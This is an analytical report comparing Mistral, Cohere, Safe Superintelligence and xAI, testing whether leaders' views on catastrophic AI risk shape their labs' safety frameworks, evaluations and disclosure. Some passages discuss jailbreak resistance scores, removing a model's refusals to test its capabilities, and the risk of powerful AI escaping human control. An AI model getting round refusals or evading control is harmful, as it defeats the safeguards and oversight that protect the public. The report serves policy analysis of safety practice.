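Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, about a month after Mensch's remarks about creating God. It promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute still had not found one.

The institute's reviewers also saw a sheet of evidence on dangerous-capability evaluations of each company's flagship model, which for Mistral was Mistral Large 3. The sheet covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research done without human help, scheming by the model, and manipulation of people. Mistral's entry for each is "Not Mentioned". The institute also found no public mention of outside testing before release, no bug bounty, and nothing on elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out abilities a model doesn't show by default.

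All nine companies share some of the blanks on Mistral's sheet, so those blanks are weak evidence about Mistral in particular. None of the companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations or a trial of how much the flagship model in question helps people cause harm.

Mistral's lack of reported manipulation tests is more revealing, because Mensch calls mass influence the real risk. If leaders' beliefs determined what their labs test, Mistral should at least test whether its models can sway opinions. Anthropic, whose chief executive he accuses of creating diversions, reported such tests, and so did Google DeepMind. Mensch could reply that Mistral has little consumer business, as he told the inquiry, and that he would counter mass influence through the choice of suppliers rather than through testing. But the lack of reported tests suggests that something besides disbelief in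 catastrophe limits the testing Mistral publishes.

Mistral may do more safety work than it publishes. Mensch testified that it has a team dedicated to security and safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published a framework either, but they got slightly higher grades than Mistral for safety frameworks because reviewers gave them credit for having such teams. Mistral may have missed similar credit because it didn't return the institute's survey. Mensch mentioned the team while explaining how Mistral improves the security of the code its models write, which he said customers ask for, and how it gives customers tools to check their applications. He didn't mention weapons or loss of control.

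Mistral's data policy follows the same commercial logic. By default, the company trains on what users type, but not if they pay for the enterprise version of its assistant or for API access.

A later model, Mistral Medium 3.5, also leaves much of the safety work to customers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, notes in its entry *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026) that the model resists attempts to override a customer's standing instructions, but that this built-in protection is no substitute for the customer's own controls.

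On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, including by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Nine days later Mistral AI published *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), which announced a choice of processing region, guaranteed service levels and a plan to pool European demand for computing. It does not mention dangerous-capability evaluations or a safety framework.

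Mistral is not known to have published a framework since then. The Seoul commitments require full publication, but the Code of Practice doesn't, so the lack of a public framework is little evidence of whether the company complies with the law.

### How its models behave in outside tests

Benchmarks that outsiders run don't depend on what Mistral publishes or what Mensch says. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected results for eight models from four sets of these benchmarks.

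| Tests | Mistral Large 3 | Next-worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety: resisting harmful requests, avoiding social bias | 0.67 | 0.80 (DeepSeek) | 0.98 (Alibaba Cloud) |
| AIR-Bench: refusing requests that laws or company policies forbid | 0.40 | 0.77 (Google DeepMind, xAI) | 0.94 (Z.ai) |
| TrustLLM: truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar traits | 0.50 | 0.57 (Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek) | 0.62 (Anthropic) |
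| Center for AI Safety dashboard: misuse, honesty, harmful conduct (lower is better) | 69.3 | 60.2 (DeepSeek) | 34.8 (Anthropic) |

Mistral came last in all four, but the HELM Safety gap is partly an artefact of the scoring. One of the benchmark's five components tests for social bias and gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer. Mistral scored 0.14 on it and Google's Gemini scored 0.00, which may reflect the form of their answers more than the content. The institute's reported average for Gemini equals the mean of its other four scores, so the zero seems to have been left out, while Mistral's 0.14 was counted. If that component were excluded for every model, Mistral would average about 0.80, slightly ahead of Z.ai.

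Mistral's weakness against misuse is harder to explain away. On HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety that measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Mistral scored 0.47 and the next-lowest model scored 0.68. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, Mistral scored about half as high as the next-worst models. Its lowest score there, 0.21, was on the group of requests that includes cybersecurity and operational misuse.

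Mistral isn't alone in scoring badly on some of the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard includes hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. Mistral and DeepSeek both got 100, the worst possible score, and Google's Gemini got 99.5. Google DeepMind tests for biological risks and publishes the results, so careful testing evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. On truthfulness, one of the traits TrustLLM measures, Mistral came second only to Anthropic.

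Most of these benchmarks used the version labeled 2512, which suggests it dates from December 2025, while several competitors' models were newer. A few months might explain some of the difference in scores, but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.40 against 0.77.

### Openness, money and customers

Mistral's record is what one would expect from a company whose leader thinks catastrophic risk is a diversion, but one would expect roughly the same record from a smaller company that gives away its weights and sells to businesses.

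Open weights are central to Mistral's strategy. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral released its first model to decentralise the market and displace established players. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, describes openness as Mistral's way to beat better-funded competitors.

Releasing model weights limits how far Mistral can monitor its users, but it doesn't explain the low refusal scores. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their leading models, and they scored 0.78 and 0.94 on AIR-Bench. China's rules on what models must refuse may explain part of this difference, but Mistral's own preferences may explain more. Mensch said that the company wants its models to follow instructions on politically loaded questions with as little bias as possible, and a lab with that preference might also want fewer refusals on other topics.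 A founder could hold this view of what AI is for whatever he thought about extinction.

A lack of money better explains why Mistral has no large testing programmes than why it has no framework. Mistral has about 1,000 employees and planned to spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026. It is small compared with its American rivals, but it could afford a written policy and some standard tests, such as Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges that several competitors use. Mensch complained to the inquiry that Mistral needs a compliance team of five, then added that it is big enough to manage.

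Mistral's valuation has also risen. *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI, cette start-up française* (M.D., 2025) put it at nearly €6 billion in February 2025, the month the framework was due. By May 2026, Mensch was putting it at €12 billion. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, some of the missing documents should have appeared as the company grew richer.

Customer demand fits the details of Mistral's safety practices better than Mensch's scepticism does. Mistral does the kinds of safety work that its buyers want, such as securing generated code and protecting business data, and it discloses almost nothing about harms that would fall on other people. Mensch's scepticism may still matter, because a more worried founder might pay for tests that no customer had requested. He would face the same commercial pressures if he were worried, and the record can't show whether he would act differently.

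Mistral's response to the AI Act could help show whether a founder's beliefs or legal duties shape a lab's safety practices. If the company starts to publish evaluations while Mensch still dismisses extreme risk as science fiction, legal duty would be the more likely cause.

### Do weaker models need less testing?

The best defence of Mistral is that its models trail the leading ones and so add little danger. If so, running the full set of tests would use scarce staff time to confirm what was already known.

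The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice accepted a version of this reasoning. Their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives examples of the models that the safety chapter covers, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code also contains a clause on "safer models". A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, using Anthropic's range of models as an example, explained that a company that has shown its largest model to be safe can rely on that work when it releases a smaller one with similar protections. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one that has already passed.

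In each case, though, somebody has to show that the model is safer. Mistral has published no such comparison, and its chief executive, Mensch, gave evidence to the contrary when he testified that its models can find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. If he is right, Mistral's models have an ability that another company thought dangerous enough to restrict, yet Mistral has reported no cyber evaluation of its flagship. If he was exaggerating, the defence still stands, but his argument that the alarm about Mythos was marketing loses much of its support.

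Both accounts might be true if Mensch's claim is read narrowly. He spoke of discovering flaws that had already been cited, which is easier than searching a whole operating system for unknown ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Mistral's models could find the cited flaws and still fall well short of that. The Decoder reported in *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* that the EU was negotiating early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable systems for cybersecurity, so European officials seem to have thought the American systems offered something extra.

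The defence also applies only while Mistral trails the leading labs. In its August announcement, Mistral describes its range as running "from frontier models to specialist ones", and it plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, many times what it has now. It therefore needs some way of noticing when it has caught up. If abilities rise predictably, as Mensch believes, Mistral could name in advance the level at which it would begin full testing. It could do this in a framework of a few pages, which would also meet part of the Seoul pledge.

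The most useful evidence for Mistral's defence would come from biology and cyberattack tests comparing its best model with the strongest open models already available. Testers would first need to remove the model's refusals, as an attacker could. If the model added no dangerous capability beyond what people could already download, Mistral's light testing would look reasonable for that model, though the missing framework would still be a broken promise. Outside researchers could run these tests without the company's permission because the weights of Mistral Large 3 are public.

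## Cohere: a similar scepticism in a business for corporate customers

Mistral's safety record could come from its founder's disbelief or from its business, and one company's record isn't enough to tell which. Cohere is a useful comparison because its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is also sceptical of extreme risk. Gomez co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. In 2019 he co-founded Cohere in Toronto, and it sells language models to businesses and governments. If a leader's disbelief were enough to produce a record like Mistral's, Cohere's record should be much the same.

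### How Gomez's position has moved

Gomez made his most dismissive comments in June 2023, when he told the Financial Times that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023). He considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable and preferred to talk about bot accounts that flood social media with one message, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. Both dangers come mostly from consumer products, which Cohere doesn't sell. That September, after Cohere had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, he told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to businesses need different rules from those selling it to consumers. His October remark, that long-term risk should be studied but shouldn't drive public policy, was milder.

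Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's non-profit research lab, declined to sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She declined because it was short enough to read out in full on a conference panel, as Brownell (2023) reports in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*. She wanted researchers to explain AI's present risks better to policymakers. She was objecting to the statement's form and priorities, so her refusal is weaker evidence of disbelief in catastrophic risk than Gomez's remarks.

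In 2024 Gomez based his scepticism partly on a forecast that AI would take "a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly" (The Canadian Press, *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*), and he doubted that doomsday scenarios would follow even then. Two years later he had largely dropped the forecast. Asked on Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) whether artificial general intelligence had arrived, he answered "in many respects, yes", and said that AI could beat people at more or less any problem its developers chose. He may have meant something modest by this, because he also thought the hardest tenth of business tasks would take a decade or more of technical work. Although he now rated AI's abilities more highly, he didn't talk more about takeover, and his main worries were lost jobs and the dependence of democracies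 on a few technology suppliers.

By September 2026 Gomez was conceding more. In his essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), he wrote, "I do not downplay the risks," and said that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Dario Amodei had just asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety, and Gomez called the idea a cartel. He mainly compared it to credit rating. In 1975 the American securities regulator approved three rating firms without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Two days after the essay, he repeated at a summit in Toronto that the risks were real, according to L'Écho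 de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026) reports that he "challenged doomsday predictions" at another conference that same week.

The analogy is a decent argument against letting a few companies certify one another, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Gomez also wrote that the large labs were using fear as a pretext. Alexander (2026) responds to that kind of charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to the big labs are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. One can accept this and still agree with Gomez that the largest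 labs shouldn't write the rules.

Under the rubric for coding leaders' statements, Gomez fits "dismisses" in June 2023 and "silent or mixed" in 2026. He is still sceptical about AI takeover, but he now warns of cyberattacks on critical systems, which could reach catastrophic scale.

### What the framework covers

Cohere published its safety framework on 11 February 2025, at the end of the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. In its announcement (2025), Cohere linked the framework to those commitments and said it was "not focused on speculative risks".

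*The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) covers two kinds of risk from what models can do: malicious use, such as help with cybercrime or the sexual exploitation of children, and harm in ordinary use, such as a summary of job applications that disadvantages one group. Cohere rates examples of each by how likely and how severe they would be inside a business. It rates discrimination in hiring as high on both. It rates malware as potentially very severe but unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff do with company software.

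Cohere declines to set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or self-replicating, because it considers the research immature. In its view, studies of biological risk look at access to information and neglect the other steps an attacker would need to take, and they don't systematically compare language models with the internet. It therefore limits its assurance to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

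The criticism has some merit, because reading about a pathogen is very different from being able to produce one. But the weakness of existing studies is also a reason to run better ones, which a developer is well placed to do because it controls its own model. Cohere's rule also lets it wait until someone else has measured a danger. By September 2026, Gomez was treating AI's ability to help cyberattackers as an observed fact, so that ability now seems to qualify for testing by Cohere's own standard.

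The framework does contain one threshold, which Cohere calls its "bright line". A new model is ready for release if tests show no significant regression from the models Cohere has already launched. This would catch a model that had become more biased or easier to break into, but not one that had become better at designing an attack, because a gain in ability isn't a regression. Declines too small to count as significant could also add up over several releases.

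At Seoul, Cohere promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but in the policy it published, it largely argued against having them. Cohere is open about this, so its policy departs from its pledge more than its conduct departs from its policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Cohere's document among twelve published frontier policies, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Cohere's sets catastrophic risk aside.

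### Testing, disclosure and weights

Before a major release, Cohere has outsiders try to break into the software package in which customers receive the model (a penetration test). It also runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Outside groups such as the US standards institute NIST may take part. Cohere pays people who report security flaws. Two civil society organisations, the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave it feedback on the framework.

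Cohere says its model cards and other documents cover its models' abilities, test results and limitations. As an example of the safety results it publishes, it cites those from BOLD, a benchmark for bias in generated text. The framework describes no evaluation of whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. Gomez, the chief executive, could presumably order one, since he delegates to the chief scientist the authority to decide whether a model is ready.

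Cohere describes Command A+ on its website as its most powerful language model yet and as "available open-source". AI companies use that label loosely, but it normally means that the weights are open and anyone may use them commercially. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cohere signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open weights, as did most of the biggest AI companies except Anthropic.

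| | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Leader on extreme risk | Debate on extinction "absurd" in 2023; risks "real" in 2026, but a few firms shouldn't set the rules | "Science fiction", and a diversion |
| Framework promised at Seoul | Published February 2025 | None found by June 2026 |
| Thresholds for catastrophic abilities | None | None published |
| Reported tests for weapons or cyberattack abilities | None in the framework | None for its flagship |
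| Outside testing before release | Penetration tests; some red teaming | No public mention |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | None found |
| Weights | Command A+ offered as open source | Public for many models, including Mistral Large 3 |
| Main customers | Businesses and governments, including banks and defence ministries | Large companies and public bodies, including the French armed forces |

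Cohere discloses more than Mistral and reports more outside checks, so a lab with a sceptical leader doesn't necessarily disclose very little. But the two labs' records on catastrophic risk are nearly the same, and neither reports tests for the dangers its leader doubts. The belief explanation therefore still fits both labs, but only as a prediction of whether they report tests for those dangers.

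### Do customers ask about catastrophe?

Customers are the obvious explanation for Cohere's extra work. In the framework, Cohere says its aims for model behaviour come from its business customers, who want models that avoid harmful answers in the languages they use, stay within set limits and don't refuse harmless requests. Cohere also uses the framework to win trust. In June 2025, when it announced a partnership to supply allied governments, it pointed defence and intelligence buyers to the document. In May 2026 Cohere announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorization, a security approval that lets US federal agencies use its models.

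This explains the penetration tests and the rewards for finding flaws well. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole difference, because Mistral sells to similar customers and has published no framework. Cohere may depend more heavily on such buyers, or North American governments may ask for more paperwork. Some of Cohere's staff may also have thought the company should keep its Seoul promise. Legal duty is an unlikely explanation, since Cohere published its framework about six months before the EU's duties on new models began.

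Customers' demand for assurance also does not seem to extend to catastrophic risk. When Cohere appointed its first chief information security officer in November 2026, it described customers asking whether they could trust AI with their "most sensitive data, critical operations, and strategic assets". Those questions are about protecting the buyer. A defence ministry has more reason than a bank to care whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but Cohere advertised its models to defence buyers for analysing internal data and planning operations. Also in November, two months after Gomez warned about cyberattacks, Cohere responded with a plan to buy the security firm AISLE to strengthen security for businesses and governments. The purchase may make customers safer, but it does not show how much Cohere's own models would help an attacker.

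Customers' wishes can even weaken safeguards. Many want to run Cohere's models on their own machines, sometimes with no internet connection. Gomez told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that Cohere then can't access the models remotely or cut off the service. He presents this as protection against a foreign government that might order a supplier to withdraw, as Washington had just done with Anthropic's Mythos. But Cohere also can't watch for misuse or take back a flawed model, much as if it had published the weights. The danger is smaller than with open weights because Cohere knows who its customers are, and it asks them to do their own monitoring.

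Cohere rated malware as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, but nobody supervises a stranger who downloads an openly released model such as Command A+. Cohere acknowledges in its framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. By that reasoning, an open release needs its own assessment that considers malicious users.

Gomez can argue more plausibly than Mensch that his company's models need less testing because they are weaker. He says that Cohere is "not trying to compete at the very frontier" and thinks it would lose if it did, while Mistral advertises frontier models. But Cohere's framework doesn't include a comparison of its models with those already available to support this argument. Cohere also markets its products as frontier AI, which makes it harder to argue that commitments about frontier models barely apply to it.

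Governments are becoming owners as well as customers. In September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). In October it announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach 7 billion Canadian dollars (Cohere, 2026). The Canadian government is contributing 1.6 billion of that in return for a promise that the company will stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). Unlike a bank, a government would suffer much of the damage from a catastrophe. If Ottawa made dangerous-capability evaluations a condition of its support, Cohere could change its testing even if Gomez's opinions stayed the same.

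The comparison with Mistral is seriously limited. Neither ranking covers both labs, since the AI Safety Index doesn't grade Cohere and Mistral never made the White House promises that Wang and colleagues scored. Most of the evidence in Cohere's favour is its own account of what it does, whereas much of the evidence against Mistral comes from an outside institute's search for documents. The institute's benchmark results also leave out Cohere, whose models could be easier to misuse than Mistral's without this being apparent from the documents.

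## Safe Superintelligence: a lab founded on safety with little to inspect

Mistral and Cohere both have sceptical leaders and sell to large organisations. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closer to being a lab whose founder fears catastrophe and which has no customers to please. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and it has not released a product. If leaders' beliefs drive safety practices, SSI should be among the most careful labs in the industry, but this is hard to check because the lab discloses so little.

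### What Sutskever has said

In its founding statement, SSI says that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, is "within reach" and that making it safe is the most important technical problem of our time. Sutskever told Bloomberg at the launch that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, which is about preventing disasters, rather than "trust and safety", the technology industry's name for work such as removing abusive posts.

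Sutskever explained his views at length on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. "The whole problem is the power," he said of advanced AI. He said a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results. He would like to cap the power of the strongest systems but isn't sure how. He also thinks developers should aim for AI that cares about sentient life, which he expects to include AI itself. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so this might be a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best criterion.

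These remarks fit the code "warns", but Sutskever doesn't think the danger is imminent. He guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and said nobody yet knew how to build it. A lab that expects to be years from building a dangerous system has less to test today than a lab that expects to train one soon.

SSI began with a plan for a "straight shot", building superintelligence without selling anything weaker first. The founders promised no distraction from "product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He said it might change because the research could take a long time and because he saw value in people being able to see powerful AI at work. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and that even most people who work on AI can't imagine the systems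 to come.

He said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the open question was what SSI would release first. SSI went another year without releasing anything, so there is little sign so far that he was trying to justify a future product, although a sceptic could point out that his change of mind would suit a company that needs revenue.

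### The Superalignment team at OpenAI

Sutskever had already tried to get a lab to act on his beliefs. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

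Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders gave it a far smaller share in the ordinary quarterly budget and routinely turned down its requests for more processors. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power.

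The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but that month it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, making the promise impossible to keep.

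The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The shortage mainly held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever had lost his standing at OpenAI by then. In November 2023 he and other board members voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. He later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he didn't formally leave the company until May 2024. Leike resigned days later.

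Kahn's sources disagreed about how much this mattered to the team. Five said the team had more trouble getting computing power after the fight over Altman, which suggests that Sutskever's influence had given it some protection. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, even a chief scientist with a seat on the board could not get what the company had publicly promised him. On either account, Sutskever's concern could not make up for the fact that other executives controlled the budget.

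*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever testified in 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". He was under oath, but he was looking back after a bitter split and while running a competitor. His willingness to lead the team in 2023 is better evidence that he cared about the problem before he had SSI to promote.

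### Money and control at SSI

At SSI, Sutskever seems to have the authority he lacked at OpenAI. Meta offered to buy the company in 2025. "I said no," he told Patel. Gross, who had been chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever announced in SSI's *Updates* (2025) that he was now chief executive and that the technical team would continue to report to him.

SSI could easily afford to write a safety framework and pay for outside testing. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. Within months it was seeking over $1 billion more at a valuation above $30 billion, although it had no revenue (Fortune, 2025). FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50 people. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)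 puts the funding at more than $7 billion.

More than half of the money seems to have come from the chipmaker Nvidia. In July 2026 the two companies announced a partnership that would give SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power about tenfold. The announcement, NVIDIA (2026), gives no sum for Nvidia's investment, but FutureSearch puts it at $5 billion. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

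SSI claims that its business model protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure, but it hasn't explained how that protection would last if investors grew impatient. Its founding statement and updates don't describe the board, the investors' rights or anyone's power to halt a training run. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports an unattributed estimate that some investors are pressing him to show progress towards a product. For now the protection appears to depend on Sutskever's resolve and his investors' patience. OpenAI had a formal safeguard against commercial pressure, a non-profit board that could dismiss the chief executive, but it failed when Sutskever and his colleagues tried to use it.

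### What SSI has published

SSI's central promise is to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but the lab doesn't explain how it would measure either one. A lab could make such a promise specific, for example by agreeing not to train a larger model until the current one had passed certain tests. SSI's promise would be harder to hold anyone to than OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team, which at least contained a number, though people still couldn't agree on what it required.

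Neither the founding statement nor the updates of 2024 and 2025 contain a safety framework, test results, a plan for outside evaluation or a signed safety pledge. SSI didn't exist when the first sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, so its absence from that group isn't evidence about its approach to safety. SSI has also published no research. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SSI's website as offering little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants for two years.

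For a few weeks in 2026, this looked like it might change. Gavin Baker, whose investment firm has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. Late that month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it, but many people guessed that it was Sutskever's. Globes then speculated that the model's design might let it keep learning after training.

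SSI released nothing in August. Unconfirmed rumours circulated again in October, according to FutureSearch, but by 25 November SSI still had not released a model, a product or a paper. Outsiders therefore have no system card to read and no public model to test. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

### The case for releasing nothing

People outside SSI can't misuse a model they have no access to. Staying out of the market may also help SSI make careful decisions, because a lab with no launch date to meet has less reason to cut a test short. Sutskever told Patel that companies with products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and that it is nice to be able to come out only when ready.

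SSI's silence is some evidence for the belief explanation, because SSI is giving up revenue, no law or customer requires it to, and its founder has named the danger he wants to avoid. But he has also given ordinary business reasons for the same policy. A company without a product doesn't need a sales force, and it can spend its computing power on research instead of on answering customers' questions. SSI may also have nothing worth selling yet. Restraint would be much easier to recognise if SSI had finished a model and then held it back because of its test results.

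Secrecy about methods can also be defended. If SSI discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as people do, publishing the method would give it to every developer, including careless ones. Sutskever thinks that even a finished product would show rivals that something different was possible, and they would start looking for it without knowing how it worked. When Patel asked how such learning might work, Sutskever said he had many opinions but circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. He didn't say whether he was worried about safety or competitors, and either would explain his answer.

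Secrecy about safety methods is harder to justify. Sutskever expects several developers to build very powerful systems at roughly the same time, and he thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first of those systems all care about sentient life. Other labs would then need to know how to make their systems safe, so a successful method would do more good if SSI shared it.

The best reply is that SSI may be unable to separate its safety methods from its capability methods. Sutskever suggested to Patel that AI's failures to learn and follow human values might be cases of unreliable generalisation, where a model applies what it learned to new situations less dependably than a person would. Fixing that would make models both safer and more capable, so SSI couldn't publish the safety advance without the capability advance. But if one discovery improves both, it is hard to see what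 keeping safety "ahead" of capabilities would involve. Even then, SSI could publish tests for dangerous behaviour without revealing how it trains its models.

### Dangers before release

Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but a model can do harm before it is released. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could behave in ways its developers didn't intend while they were using it for their own research. Sutskever's main fear is of a system whose power people can't control, and such a system could be dangerous without being on sale. Most of the legal duties on AI developers begin with a release or depend on revenue, so regulators have little reason to examine SSI for now.

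Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has a model that could do serious harm. In 2025 Patel doubted that SSI had enough computing power to compete, since by public estimates OpenAI was spending more each year on experiments than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough to prove its ideas, because its rivals used much of their computing power to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. If Patel was right, SSI may have had little worth testing at the time. This excuse will be weaker in the future, since SSI plans to train on a far larger scale after the Nvidia deal.

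Patel made a different argument against building in private. He said aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason superhuman AI should be an exception. The argument works well when each failure is small enough to survive and learn from. It is less reassuring for the kind of system Sutskever worries about, because nobody might be able to correct the first serious failure. Gradual release is a reasonable compromise if the early versions are weak enough that their mistakes are tolerable.

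The product Sutskever imagines would make testing harder. He describes releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. An evaluation before release would measure what the system could do on its first day. After a year of work it might have abilities that the testers never saw, so SSI would have to keep testing the system and decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw the system. SSI has not said how it would do this.

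His comparison with nuclear safety is also an argument against the company's secrecy. Reactor operators keep some information confidential, but inspectors can enter their plants and order changes, and no inspector is known to have that authority over SSI.

SSI has already let an outsider see its closely guarded research without publishing its methods. Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to that research. Nvidia was deciding whether to invest in SSI and supply it with chips, which is very different from checking whether its models are safe. But SSI could offer a safety evaluator such as METR similar access under a similar duty of confidentiality.

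### Where SSI fits in the comparison

SSI has not disclosed how it tests its models, and this doesn't show that its testing is poor. The company therefore can't count as evidence for or against the claim that founders who worry about catastrophic risk test their models more.

SSI's disclosure is easier to judge. Cohere, whose chief executive once called debate about extinction absurd, has told the public far more about its safety procedures than SSI has, so a founder's fear of catastrophe doesn't guarantee openness. The gap is partly because Cohere has models to describe, but a lab can publish a safety framework before it has a model. SSI's lack of customers and legal duties explains its silence better, since no customer or regulator is known to have asked it for such documents.

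SSI could become one of the most informative cases if it published more, because a worried founder with the money and control to act on his beliefs is a good test of the belief explanation. It could name the abilities that would make it stop training, or release a thorough system card for its first model and have outsiders test it. It could also report how much of the computing power from the Nvidia deal goes to safety research. Sutskever can presumably set that share himself, whereas at OpenAI other executives decided how much his safety team received.

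## xAI and Z.ai: leaders who warn and labs that score poorly

Safe Superintelligence publishes too little to show whether a worried founder runs a careful lab, but more evidence is available about xAI. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of models built into his social network, X, and sold to businesses and programmers. Musk has the money and control to order whatever testing he wants. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai, is a second case because he signed a call to ban superintelligence. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, xAI got an F and Z.ai a D-.

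### Musk's warnings

Fortune (2025) dates Musk's public warnings of an existential threat to 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI and nine years before he founded xAI. Those early warnings are good evidence of what he believed because they predate his lab.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that asked all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In a disclosure about its training data, xAI (2025) says it was founded that same month and began training its first model, Grok 1, around August. Grok 1 was weaker than GPT-4, so training it didn't break the letter's terms. But Musk was setting up a competitor while asking the leading lab to wait, which gave people a reason to doubt his motives.

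In 2024, Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. His support is harder to explain as self-interest, because the bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to xAI too.

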